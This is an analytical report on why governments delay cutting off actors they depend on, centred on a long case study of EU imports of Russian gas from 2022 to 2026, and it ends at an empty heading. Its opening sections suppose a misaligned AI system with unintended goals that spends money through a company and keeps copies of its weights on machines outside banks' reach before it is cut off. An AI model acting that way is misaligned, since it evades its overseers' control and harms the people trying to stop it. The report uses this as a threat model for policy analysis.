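# Reluctance to cut off an actor the economy depends on

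## Why cutting off an actor can hurt the one who cuts

States and regulators often hesitate to act against an actor on which their own economy depends. The European Union kept buying Russian gas for years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Widely used AI systems pose the same problem. Suppose a government suspects, without proof, that an AI system is pursuing goals its makers never intended, and thousands of firms already use the system to write their software, answer their customers and pay their suppliers. Freezing the system would end any danger, but it would also immediately stop that work, whether or not the suspicion was right. The government may well wait.

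A *cut-off* ends trade, payments or service with an actor, or use of what it supplies, whether by sanction, ban, prosecution, suspension or removal. The *loss from a cut-off* is the harm it does to the party that imposes it and to the people that party answers for. *Dependence* is how much losing the actor's supply or service would hurt, given the available substitutes. *Substitution*, or replacing that supply or service with another, reduces the loss from a cut-off over time.

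### Why the timing matters

The length of the wait matters because money is useful only while others honour it. A bank balance is a claim on the bank, which promises to pay out the sum or transfer it when the holder asks. A contract is a claim on the other party, and courts enforce both. The bank, the other party and the courts can all refuse. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, might hold a billion dollars through a company, but the money would be useless to it once its banks stopped carrying out its instructions. A builder halfway through its new data centre could walk off the site, and a court probably wouldn't order the builder back.

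An AI can still benefit from what it bought before others stopped honouring its claims. The computers it rented and the people it paid have already done their work, and copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may be running on machines that no bank controls. Wealth therefore gives a hostile AI roughly as much power as it can buy before that point, and a small fortune that it has a year to spend may be worth more than a large one that it has only a week to spend. Cryptocurrency weakens this argument somewhat because no bank stands between the payer and the payee, but a seller still has to accept the coins and expect to be able to spend them.

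States already use refusals of this kind against each other. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), begins with the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018. Many of the penalties the United States then reimposed applied to foreign firms, including firms with no presence on American soil. Those firms had to take the penalties seriously because so much of the world's finance runs through the United States. Banks and states can therefore make an adversary's money useless, but they may choose to do so very late.

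### Three delays

*Recognition delay* is the time between an actor becoming dangerous and the responsible institution judging that it is. *Decision delay* runs from that judgement to a binding decision to cut the actor off. *Execution delay* runs from the decision until the supply or use actually ends. If an AI system turns dangerous in January, its regulator judges it dangerous in April, the government signs an order in June and the last firm switches the system off in September, the delays are three, two and three months, and the system can spend money during all eight months.

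This report measures each case that follows by these intervals, though they can be hard to date. Even in hindsight, nobody may know when an actor became dangerous, and officials can reach a judgement in private long before they state it. Firms can also start looking for a replacement while the government is still arguing, which shortens the later execution delay.

### Trade as a source of power

The modern theory of how trade gives one country power over another goes back to the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The book starts from the fact that any sovereign state can interrupt its exports and imports at any time. A trading partner that would suffer from the interruption has a reason not to give offence, and Hirschman called the resulting power the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the partner gains from the trade,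 how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped, and how powerful the domestic interests that depend on the trade are.

Hirschman had in mind a state that threatens to stop trading, but a customer is reluctant to stop buying because it would suffer the same loss. A country that would lose a tenth of its income if its supplier closed the border would also lose that tenth if it closed the border itself. The supplier therefore need not threaten anything, or even want influence, for the customer to be cautious.

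The book "sank like a stone", the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in March 2026, with one brief summary in the *American Political Science Review*. Economists have taken it up in earnest only recently. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes one such effort, a working paper in which Ernest Liu and David Yang test Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

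Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes *sensitivity*, the cost an outside shock causes before a country has changed its policies, from *vulnerability*, the cost that remains after the country has adapted as far as it can. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a stoppage. If the first can switch to domestic sources at moderate expense and the second can't, only the second is badly vulnerable. For a government considering a cut-off, sensitivity is roughly the cost of acting tomorrow, and vulnerability the cost of acting after long preparation.

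A country can depend more on one trading partner than on another with which it trades just as much. *The Ties that Bind* (Wesseler 2024), a working paper, estimates how much a country's real wages would fall if it stopped trading with one partner and nothing else changed. The loss depends on how much of each product comes from the partner, how much other industries and consumers need it, and how easily buyers can switch. In an invented example, Germany imports $6 billion of goods from Russia and $6 billion from Qatar. Gas accounts for $5 billion of the Russian imports, and machinery for $5 billion of the Qatari imports. Ending trade with Russia lowers German real wages by 29%, compared with 13% for Qatar, because gas is harder to replace and more of the economy runs on it.

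The real figures are smaller but just as uneven. China supplied about 8% of Brazil's imports in 2007 and about 10% of Thailand's. Wesseler estimates that ending trade with China would have reduced real wages by 1.2% in Brazil and by more than 5% in Thailand. These are losses before anyone has had time to find another supplier, so they measure sensitivity. Wesseler also sets out equations for the long run but leaves the estimates to a later version. Those estimates are needed to work out what a government gains by preparing, which is the difference between the short-run and long-run losses.

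Farrell and Newman think this tradition focuses too much on pairs of countries. In their account, power comes from the shape of the network. Finance, communications and some supply chains tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to join the network that most others already use. One such hub is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A state with legal authority over a hub and the right domestic institutions can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. In their reading, the United States can make internet companies hand over information but has no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet.

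Both effects bear on the three delays. A state that sees the traffic through a hub has a better chance of recognising a hostile actor early, and a state that can close the hub to that actor can quickly carry out its decision. These advantages assume that the hostile actor uses the hub. If the actor *is* the hub, everyone who connects through it loses something when it closes. Leaving it is also hard. Farrell and Newman point out that a challenger to an established hub must offer something better and persuade many users to move together.

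Farrell and Newman argue that hubs in lopsided networks tend to entrench themselves, at least in the short to medium term, whereas Keohane and Nye expected such networks to even out over time as others filled the gaps. If Keohane and Nye are right, cutting off a hub will do less harm to those who wait, because substitutes will appear more or less by themselves. If Farrell and Newman are right, the harm will fall only when somebody pays to build an alternative.

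### Do states spare the partners they need?

If the theory holds, states should impose fewer sanctions on partners they depend on. The strongest statistical support comes from *The Hegemon's Purse* (Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, 2008). It examined what predicted the start of a sanctions episode, using 617,122 observations that covered nearly every ordered pair of countries in every year from 1978 to 2000. The underlying data contained only 115 episodes, 69 of them American. The paper measured dependence as a country's total trade with the potential target, divided by the country's own GDP. When that figure rose from the mean to one standard deviation above it, the risk that the country would start sanctions fell by 93%.

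In the same model, however, countries with larger exports in absolute terms were more likely to impose sanctions, with a risk 138% higher for an increase of one standard deviation. This is compatible with the first result because a big exporter has more to withhold, and it can bear the loss unless the trade makes up a large share of its own economy. The United States, which trades a great deal but depends little on most of its partners, is consistent with both results.

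The estimate behind the 93% figure is only about twice its standard error, so it barely passes the usual test of significance. Drury, James and Peksen (2014), in *Neo-Kantianism and Coercive Diplomacy*, describe it as weak evidence for a mild effect. Their study covers 1971 to 2000 and treats threats and sanctions as separate steps. They expected economic interdependence to make threats more common, since a threat causes the sender no initial losses and frightens a partner with much to lose. They expected it to make sanctions rarer, because imposing them does cause the sender losses. These losses can outlast the sanctions, since exporters who leave a market may have to fight to regain their share. The data supported the prediction about threats, but interdependence had no statistically significant effect on the decision to impose sanctions.

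The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery also count an officially recorded threat as the start of an episode, so their finding that dependence suppresses episodes conflicts with a finding that interdependence encourages threats. The studies use different collections of sanctions, and with so few cases a handful of coding decisions could matter. Selection may also hide an effect in the later study, because a threat that works never leads to a sanction, which leaves only the disputes that are hard to settle.

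Wesseler's paper comes closest to measuring time. For 12,486 pairs of countries, it counts the years between 1987 and 2017 in which one had sanctions on the other. More dependent countries had trade and travel sanctions in place for fewer years. For all types of sanctions combined, the relationship was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Wesseler rightly presents these results as correlations, because countries that get on well trade more and sanction each other less.

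Wesseler provides evidence that is closer to causal on a related question, whether economic dependence affects how countries vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Air freight became about ten times cheaper between 1955 and 2004, which helped trade most between countries whose air route is much shorter than their sea route. Wesseler uses this variation in trade, which politics did not cause, to estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in dependence brings a country's votes closer to its partner's by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The result is uncertain because the effect reverses sign on one of the three measures of voting similarity. If the result holds, dependence influences a government's general stance well before anyone proposes a sanction.

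*Trade Composition and Acquiescence to Sanction Threats* argues that substitution also matters for countries threatened with sanctions, because dependence makes them give in mainly when the two sides trade different kinds of goods. When both make and trade the same kinds, the threatened country can more easily replace lost imports with its own products, and the link between dependence and giving in weakens towards zero.

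These studies measure how often states threaten or impose sanctions, how many years the sanctions last, and how successful they are. They do not record when a government came to see its partner as dangerous, so their data can't separate late sanctions from early ones or divide the delay into its parts. Evidence for that has to come from individual cases.

### When acting is worth the cost

A small piece of arithmetic shows why dependence would delay even a government that reasoned perfectly. It is a simplified illustration and no real government calculates this way. Let *p* be the probability that the actor is hostile, *H* the harm that a cut-off would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of cutting off. The government pays *C* in either case but prevents *H* only if the suspicion is right. Cutting off is worth it when

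*pH* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

With *H* at 1,000 and *C* at 10, the government should act as soon as it puts the probability above 1%. If its economy has come to rely on the actor and *C* is 300, it should wait until the probability passes 30%.

Suppose the government starts at a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each month's evidence doubles the odds. After one month the odds are 2 to 99, or about 2%, and after six months they are 64 to 99, or about 39%. The number of months needed to reach the threshold is log₂[99 × *C*/(*H* − *C*)]. For *C* = 300, the expression in brackets is about 42.4, so reaching the threshold takes about 5.4 months.

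| Cost of cutting off, with *H* = 1,000 | Probability needed | Months until the evidence gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 300 | 30% | 5.4 |
| 500 | 50% | 6.6 |
| 900 | 90% | 9.8 |
| 1,000 or more | 100% or more | never |

The government interprets the same evidence the same way in every row, and only the cost of acting differs. Once *C* reaches *H*, the government may be certain that the actor is hostile and still be better off, by its own standards, tolerating it. The delay also depends heavily on how fast evidence arrives. If the odds double every six months instead of every month, a government with *C* = 300 waits about 32 months before acting.

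The probability a government requires before it cuts off an actor depends on whose harm it counts in *H*. Part of the damage a hostile actor does may fall on other countries or on people with no say in the decision. A government that counts only 400 of the 1,000 will want a probability of 75% before it accepts a loss of 300. A suspension of a few days, which firms can sit out, does far less economic damage than a permanent ban, so a weaker suspicion can justify it.

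The rule so far treats *C* as fixed, but a government can often bring it down by waiting, as firms find other suppliers or build up stocks. A month's delay pays when the cost of cutting off falls during that month by more than the harm to expect in it. Say that a hostile actor would do harm of 50 a month and that substitution takes 20 a month off the cost. At a probability of 30% the expected harm of one more month is 15, so waiting saves 5. At 50% the expected harm is 25 and waiting loses 5. The break-even point is 40%. (This leaves out what the government may learn in the extra month, which is a further reason to wait.)

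Both assumptions in that comparison can be wrong. Cutting off the actor may become more damaging during the wait, because customers keep signing up and dropping their old suppliers. Delay then increases both the damage from the cutoff and the harm the actor does in the meantime. That harm may also vary from month to month. An actor that sees its customers preparing to leave has a reason to do its worst before they finish, and a single very bad month can outweigh everything gained by waiting through the quiet ones.

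### Delays that the rule does not justify

A government that waits because *C* is high and falling is acting sensibly, at least by this arithmetic. Other causes can produce an equally long delay that is much harder to justify.

Lobbying can make a government too reluctant to cut off an actor. The losses from a cut-off often fall on a few firms that know exactly what they stand to lose, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and spread across many people. Hirschman's point about interests that live off the trade applies to these firms. If ministers hear mainly from them, they may treat a cost of 100 to the country as if it were 300, and require a 30% probability of harm before acting when 10% would be enough.

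Sometimes action is delayed because several parties have to agree. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery note that American sanctions need a deal between two parties in Congress, whereas the European Union must overcome divisions within and between many member states. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about finance, where the United States and its allies can use both the panopticon and the chokepoint only as long as they agree. Suppose three states would each suffer a harm of 1,000, and cutting off the actor would cost them 10, 100 and 300. If two votes are enough, they can act at 10%, after three and a half months. If each has a veto, they can act only at 30%, when the most dependent member is ready. If they compensated one another so that each bore an equal share of the total cost of 410, all three would be ready at about 14%, after four months.

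Wishful belief causes harm through its effect on *p*. People who would suffer from a cut-off have a motive to find the evidence unconvincing, and they may discount it without being dishonest. If the evidence warrants doubling the odds each month but officials raise them by only half, they reach the 30% threshold after 9.2 months instead of 5.4. Unlike the other causes, this one directly lengthens the recognition delay.

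These reasons for delay look alike from outside, since in each case the government has not acted yet, but they tend to leave different traces. A government that is waiting for the cost to fall should be signing contracts with other suppliers and setting dates. If it is doing neither, waiting for a lower cost does not justify the delay. Lobbying tends to show in exemptions that fit particular firms, and a veto in concessions to whichever member held out. Wishful belief is the hardest to detect. The best sign of it is probably that those who depend on the actor judge it differently from people who have seen the same evidence and have nothing to lose.

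## Europe's purchases of Russian gas after the 2022 invasion

For decades before 2022, Russia supplied 35–45% of the European Union's gas. Most of it came through pipelines under long-term contracts with the state-controlled company Gazprom, according to ACER (2026), the EU's agency for energy regulators. Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, EU leaders agreed to end the trade. They did not pass a law to do so until January 2026, and European companies were still buying Russian gas that December.

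### Nord Stream 2

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the EU put sanctions on Russian banks, arms firms and oil technology but did not restrict gas. The European Commission, the EU's executive, saw a risk to supply and that October published tests of how each member state would cope with six months without Russian gas. Gazprom's sales to Europe and Turkey still rose from about 147 billion cubic metres in 2014 to about 200 billion in 2018. In 2015 Gazprom and five western European companies agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipes under the Baltic Sea to Germany. One of the five, the chemical group BASF, transferred Germany's largest gas storage site to Gazprom in an asset swap the same year.

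Gazprom finished the Nord Stream 2 pipeline in September 2021. Before it could open, German law required the economy ministry to judge whether certifying the operator would endanger gas supply in Germany or the EU. The ministry decided on 26 October 2021 that it wouldn't. On 22 February 2022, the day after Vladimir Putin recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as states, Chancellor Olaf Scholz had the ministry withdraw that judgement, which halted the certification.

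The October judgement may have been an honest mistake. The legal question was narrow, and an extra pipeline does add capacity. The Soviet Union had kept delivering gas to the West through the Cold War. The interruptions of 2006 and 2009 arose from disputes between Russia and Ukraine over prices and transit, and a route that avoided Ukraine looked like a solution.

The ministry also had contrary evidence. ACER traces the breakdown of the relationship to the summer of 2021, when Gazprom stopped selling gas for prompt delivery and was slow to refill large storage sites in the EU before the winter. In a joint statement with the United States that July, Germany promised to act if Russia used energy as a weapon. Very little about the pipes or contracts changed between October and February, but a new government took office in Berlin and Russia's intentions became much clearer.

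Poland, Ukraine and the United States had warned against the pipeline for years, but each had its own interest in the matter. Ukraine earned fees from the gas that crossed its territory, and the United States had gas of its own to sell. Lithuania is a more useful comparison. Until 2014 it bought all its gas from Gazprom, so by import share it depended on Russia more than Germany did. That year it opened a floating terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it, and in April 2022 it stopped buying Russian gas. Heavy dependence evidently didn't stop Lithuanians from seeing Russia as a danger. But they had paid some of the highest gas prices in Europe, whereas German industry got cheap gas and held stakes in the fields and pipelines that supplied it.

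Germany's error looks only partly honest, because officials in Berlin knew that Russia might use gas as a weapon but gave the possibility little weight while the trade was profitable. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, a former foreign minister, said in April 2022 that holding on to Nord Stream 2 had clearly been a mistake and that Germany's partners had warned against it. Angela Merkel, chancellor until December 2021, said in October 2022 that she regretted nothing, since pipeline gas had been cheaper than LNG. The recognition delay was seven or eight months if counted from Gazprom's conduct in the summer of 2021, or nearly eight years if counted from Russia's seizure of Crimea.

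Giving up Nord Stream 2 did not affect German consumers at the time, because it had never delivered any gas. Nord Stream 1, the older pipeline beside it, carried a large part of Germany's gas supply, and the government left it running.

### Coal first, then oil, then gas

Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves within days of the invasion but took longer to act on energy. According to the European Commission, EU leaders declared at Versailles in March 2022 that they would phase out Russian energy. A failure to recognise the danger cannot explain the delay after that date.

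| Fuel | Russian share of EU imports before the war | Binding decision | End of imports | Months from invasion to decision | Months from invasion to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | about 45% | 8 April 2022 | 10 August 2022 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Seaborne crude oil | 27% (all oil) | 3 June 2022 | 5 December 2022 | 3 | 9 |
| LNG | 45% (all gas) | 23 October 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 44 | 58 |
| Pipeline gas | 45% (all gas) | 26 January 2026 | 30 September 2027 | 47 | 67 |

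*(Dates for gas are those for long-term contracts.)*

This order matches how easily buyers could replace each fuel, rather than the size of Russia's share. Russia's share was about the same for coal and gas, yet the decisions came more than three years apart. Coal travels in ordinary bulk carriers, so a ship from Colombia or South Africa can unload where a Russian one used to. Seaborne oil is almost as easy to replace. Pipeline oil was harder to replace, and the EU's ban exempted the crude that Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia received through the Druzhba pipeline. Hungary had held up the whole ban for about four weeks to get that exemption.

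Pipeline gas is the hardest to replace, because a new supplier needs either another pipeline to the customer or a plant to liquefy the gas and a terminal to receive it. Germany had no LNG terminal when the war began. It opened its first, a floating one at Wilhelmshaven, in December 2022.

Russian LNG fits this explanation less well. It arrives by ship, as coal does, but the EU banned it three and a half years after coal. For the first year or two, the world had little LNG to spare, which was a good reason to wait. Later, contracts probably mattered more. MarineLink's *EU Commission clarifies all Russian LNG trade is banned from 2027* (2026) lists France's TotalEnergies, Spain's Naturgy and Germany's SEFE, which the German state has owned since 2022, among the holders of long-term purchase contracts. Such contracts usually oblige the buyer to pay whether or not it takes the gas, so a company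 that stopped importing on its own might have had to keep paying Russia. It needed a legal ban to release it, and a ban under sanctions law required the vote of every member state.

### The dispute over a German embargo

In March 2022 the German government faced calls to stop buying Russian energy immediately. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated what that would cost the economy. It used a model of many industries that trade with each other and with other countries to trace how an energy shortage would spread along supply chains. It also used a much simpler model that treats the whole economy as a single production function, a formula relating output to gas and all other inputs.

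A standard formula of this kind shows what the argument was about. Let *a* be the share of gas in the value of output, and *g* the fraction of the normal gas supply that remains. Output, as a fraction of its normal level, is then

*Y* = [*a* × *g*^(−*r*) + 1 − *a*]^(−1/*r*), with *r* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily firms and households replace gas with other things when gas gets scarce and expensive. If *σ* is 0.1, a 10% rise in the relative price of gas reduces its relative use by about 1%. The table uses illustrative round numbers, with gas making up 1% of output and the economy losing 30% of its gas.

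| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0 | 30% |

If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy can replace gas with other inputs, is zero, every product needs gas in a fixed proportion, and losing 30% of the gas cuts output by 30%. Lowering the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the loss almost five times as large, although both values describe an economy that can hardly replace gas. An economist and a factory manager could therefore agree that substitution was very hard and still disagree about whether losing the gas would cause a recession or a collapse.

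Bachmann and colleagues estimated that GDP would fall by 0.5–3% in the short run, compared with 4.5% during the pandemic in 2020. They called the effects substantial but manageable. Others forecast larger losses. Germany's leading economic institutes calculated in April 2022 that an immediate stop would cost €220 billion over two years, about 6.5% of one year's output. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated that a stop could reduce output in 2022 by up to 5%.

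Ministers and executives warned of worse damage than the economists had estimated. Scholz told a television interviewer in late March that the economists were wrong, and that it was irresponsible to add up mathematical models that didn't really work. His economy minister, Robert Habeck, warned of mass unemployment and poverty. BASF's chief executive, Martin Brudermüller, said that an embargo could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War. Scholz also made the political argument that sanctions shouldn't hurt Europe more than they hurt Russia's leaders.

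Industry argued that some processes can't run on a little less gas. BASF said its main plant at Ludwigshafen would have to close completely if its supply fell below about half, and other factories needed the chemicals made there. This argument implies that the elasticity is close to zero, at least for a few months. The economists replied that a country can import the product instead of the gas. Ammonia, for instance, takes a lot of gas to make but can be shipped, so a fertiliser producer can buy it abroad. In the 2024 version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues say the loss was manageable because the energy imports themselves were replaced and because of this kind of reallocation along the production chain.

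BASF knew its own plants better than any economist did. But it had also helped to finance Nord Stream 2 and owned most of a company with gas fields in Siberia, so the government had reason to discount its warning. Ministers showed little sign of discounting it in public. Scholz didn't say which of the models' assumptions he thought was wrong.

### Russia stopped the gas first

Gazprom cut supplies before Germany had decided whether to stop buying Russian gas. On 27 April 2022 it cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to use a new rouble payment scheme. Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark lost deliveries in May and June. Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1 to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, and stopped it at the end of August. Explosions in September left three of the four Nord Stream lines inoperable.

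*The Power of Substitution* (2023), by the economists Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann, examined how Germany coped. Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Output fell in the industries that use the most energy, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly, and the economy had a mild recession. Moll and Schularick had co-written *What if?*, so they were assessing their own forecast, but Germany clearly lost most of its Russian gas without an economic collapse.

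The episode wasn't a full test of an embargo starting in April 2022, because Russian gas kept flowing to Germany for five more months and some of it went into storage. The winter was also mild, and the government promised up to €200 billion in relief, which moved some of the loss from firms and households to taxpayers. Wholesale gas prices in Europe passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times their usual level before 2021, and poorer importers such as Pakistan lost cargoes to European buyers who could pay more. But German gas stores were still about 64% full at the end of March 2023, an unusually high level. Germany probably could have managed an embargo in April 2022, at a higher cost and with some risk if the winter had turned cold.

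Both camps had been debating a loss that Germany could choose to bear, but Russia imposed much of it anyway, at a time of its own choosing. The waiting rule in the previous section counts the cost of cutting off as money saved for as long as a government waits, which is true only while the supplier keeps supplying. If Berlin had put the chance of a Russian stop within the year at 60%, it should have expected waiting to save only 40% of the cost. It should also have considered that a hostile supplier will stop just before winter if it can, whereas Germany could have stopped buying in spring. Waiting still had some value, because Germany used the months to fill its stores and find floating terminals.

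The same thing happened across the EU, where ACER finds that Russian pipeline gas had fallen to around 8% of gas supply by September 2023, with Russian LNG at another 5–6%. Russia's share had fallen by around 30 percentage points before the EU banned any gas imports. Europeans did a lot to cope, by using less gas and buying more from Norway and the United States, but Gazprom itself made much of the original cut. Europeans chose to keep buying the Russian gas that remained. The Commission says that Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 45% when the war began to 12% in 2025. ACER puts the recent figure slightly higher, at 14–15% of imports, or 12–13% of demand.

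### The 2026 ban

The EU first banned Russian LNG in October 2025, in a package of sanctions. On 26 January 2026 it adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/261, which also covers pipeline gas. The regulation is permanent, while sanctions lapse unless every member government agrees every six months to renew them. New contracts for Russian gas became illegal on 18 March 2026. Contracts signed before 17 June 2025 got a transition period, and the European Parliament's *EU to phase out imports of Russian gas* reports that negotiators shortened this period for most of those contracts.

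| | Short-term contracts end | Long-term contracts end |
|---|---|---|
| LNG | 25 April 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Pipeline gas | 17 June 2026 | 30 September 2027 |

The Commission can move the last of these dates to 1 November 2027 if a country looks unlikely to fill its gas stores for the winter. Importers need prior authorisation for each delivery, except from approved countries such as Norway and the United States. Each member state must set maximum fines for companies of at least 3.5% of worldwide annual turnover, €40 million or three times the estimated value of the transaction. For individuals, the maximum must be at least €2.5 million.

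There is also an emergency clause, and accounts of it differ. The Commission's summary describes suspending the duty to prove where gas comes from, for up to four weeks at a time, when a country has declared a supply emergency. EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (2026) describes a power to suspend the restriction on short-term contracts for the same period. The second would be the broader exemption because it would openly allow new purchases of Russian gas. Neither version would let a company resume buying under a long-term contract for years at a time.

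Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation and Bulgaria abstained, according to High North News. The two opponents could not block it because the EU passed it as a trade and energy law, which needs only a qualified majority. Both then went to the EU's Court of Justice. Hungary announced its case on 2 February, according to Agence Europe's *Regulation on move away from Russian gas published in Official Journal*, and Slovakia filed on 24 April. MLex's *Slovakia challenges Russian gas phaseout regulation at EU’s top court* (2026) reports Slovakia's arguments that the ban is really a sanction and so needed unanimity, that it is disproportionate, and that the EU didn't give adequate reasons for it.

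The economic complaint from Hungary and Slovakia has substance. ACER estimates that both countries got 70–80% of their gas from Russia in 2024, and Greece 50–55% of its imports. Gas provides about a third of Hungary's energy. Slovakia used to receive Russian gas through Ukraine, and when that route closed at the end of 2024, it brought in some of the lost gas through Hungary. Slovakia's foreign minister, Juraj Blanár, asked for a transition that took account of each country's "real capacities", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Slovakia files lawsuit at EU court*. Hungary and Slovakia both have links to neighbours that buy gas elsewhere, so they mainly stand to lose a price advantage and some security in a cold winter. Those are real losses, although four years is a long time to prepare for them.

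A change of government doesn't seem to have ended the Hungarian case. Péter Magyar, who is friendlier towards the EU, won power from Viktor Orbán in the spring. In April, The Kyiv Independent's *Slovakia takes EU to court over Russia energy phase-out* noted that it was unclear whether Magyar would continue the suit. In November the court closed two other cases at Hungary's request, both about military funding for Ukraine, according to *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026) from РАПСИ, a Russian state agency. The gas cases were still before the court on 11 November, according to *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026) from ПРАЙМ, another Russian agency. The new government may still want the gas even though it dislikes Moscow, or it may not have got round to withdrawing the suit.

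### Imports rose in 2026

The first months of the ban coincided with a new energy crisis. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and LNG passes, closed to shipping. From January to May, the EU received 7% more Russian pipeline gas and 11% more Russian LNG than a year earlier. For the period after 18 March, when the regulation took effect, ACER found a 17% increase in Russian LNG deliveries.

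ACER suggests three causes: companies took deliveries early because a stricter ban was coming, they needed to replace Gulf supplies, and some Russian cargoes that used to change ships in EU ports on their way elsewhere may have stayed in the EU. The EU had banned such transfers from March 2025 to hurt Russia, so the ban may have increased the EU's own imports. ACER can't tell how much each cause contributed. Customs declarations for January to April show a fall in imports, but ACER attributes this mainly to slow paperwork.

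The law left ample room for the increase. Long-term contracts that remained valid covered 45–55 billion cubic metres a year, while imports were about 35 billion. By early June no importer had applied to use an old short-term contract, because companies sign these only weeks before delivery and none signed before June 2025 was still outstanding. The April deadline therefore blocked no deliveries, and companies could still take more gas under their long-term contracts. In May, 23 of the 25 cargoes from Yamal LNG, Russia's big Arctic gas project, went to the EU, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe still can't kick its Russian gas habit*.

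Later in the year, EU imports of Russian LNG fell by 46% in August, to their lowest monthly level since the invasion, then rose by 60% in September. Isaac Levi of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air gave these figures in Forbes Greece's *Η ενεργειακή κρίση απειλεί το χρονοδιάγραμμα της ΕΕ για το ρωσικό LNG* (2026). The EU bought about as much in September as it had a year earlier but paid 73% more. The centre also estimates that the Hormuz crisis added about €31 billion to Russia's oil and gas export revenue in six months.

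European gas prices had fallen to around €25 per megawatt-hour in early 2024, and a ban on Russian LNG would have done much less damage then than during a war in the Gulf. Nobody could have predicted the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but the longer a government waits for a cut-off to become cheaper, the more likely it is that some shock will make it more expensive.

### Greek ships

Greece also won a concession, which protected its shipping interests. In a letter of 1 June 2026, the office of the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, stated that from 2027 EU companies could not trade Russian LNG, even with buyers outside the EU. In July the Greek government refused to approve a new package of sanctions unless European shipowners could keep carrying the gas to those buyers. Ulvin (2026), in *EU ville forby handel av russisk gass*, explains that the concession helped Dynagas, a Greek company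 with eleven ships on contract to Yamal LNG. Seven of them can break through ice, cost around $300 million each and are hard to use anywhere else.

After several weeks the other governments gave way. The exemption covers contracts from before the invasion, limits each company to the volume it carried in 2025, and runs until 25 July 2027, after which the member states can extend it a year at a time. Greece argued that a ban would hand the business to Chinese and other shipowners. But Ulvin cites an estimate by the Center for High North Logistics at Norway's Nord University that a full ban on European ships would halve the fleet available for Russian LNG in 2027. Russia is buying and building replacement ships, so each year of exemption gives it more time to prepare for a ban.

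### What the purchases paid for

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in December 2025 that the EU's monthly payments for Russian fossil fuels had fallen from €12 billion at the start of the war to €1.5 billion. According to Levi's group, the EU paid €21.9 billion for these fuels in the war's third year, more than the €18.7 billion of financial aid it gave Ukraine in 2024. The Commission puts spending on gas alone at about €10 billion a year. Yamal LNG sold the EU €7.2 billion of gas in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK moves to curb Russian LNG shipping as the EU holds back*. Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) reported a higher figure in early December 2026.

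Alexander Kirk, who campaigns for sanctions at the environmental group Urgewald, says the purchases finance the war. In *The EU's Russian Gas Ban Is Coming*, Kirk (2026) stresses the value of the short route to Europe. A tanker can load at the Yamal plant in the Arctic, unload in Belgium or France and go straight back for more. Voyages to Asia would take much longer, especially in winter, so the same fleet could move less gas. European customers would therefore be hard to replace. Between January and October 2026, four of every five tons shipped from Yamal went to the EU.

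Not all of the money reaches the Russian state. TotalEnergies and a Chinese company together own 40% of Yamal LNG, and Greenpeace calculated that the project paid $9.5 billion in taxes from 2022 to 2024, a little over $3 billion a year. That is a small part of what Russia spends on the war, but it could still buy a large number of drones.

Defenders of delay argued that Ukraine would need European money and weapons for years, and that voters would have to keep agreeing to pay for them. In April 2026 the EU approved a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, about nine times a year's spending on Russian gas. If an earlier ban had raised energy prices enough to bring down the governments behind such loans, Ukraine could have lost more than Russia. This was a serious argument in the spring of 2022, because nobody knew how Europe would get through the winter.

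The argument that Europe had to keep buying Russian gas to preserve support for Ukraine grew weaker after the winter of 2022–23. Support survived that winter, when gas cost far more than it would have under an LNG ban in 2024. The argument also doesn't explain the purchases by Hungary under Orbán and Slovakia under Robert Fico, whose governments bought Russian gas while resisting aid to Ukraine. Delay is useful only to countries that prepare for a cutoff. Most of the EU did prepare, and Norway now supplies about 30% of the EU's gas imports, while the United States provides more than 60% of its LNG. Hungary and Slovakia also had an exemption to keep buying Russian crude oil, and Forbes Greece quotes the criticism that they used it to preserve their dependence instead of reducing it.

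### Where the January deadline stands

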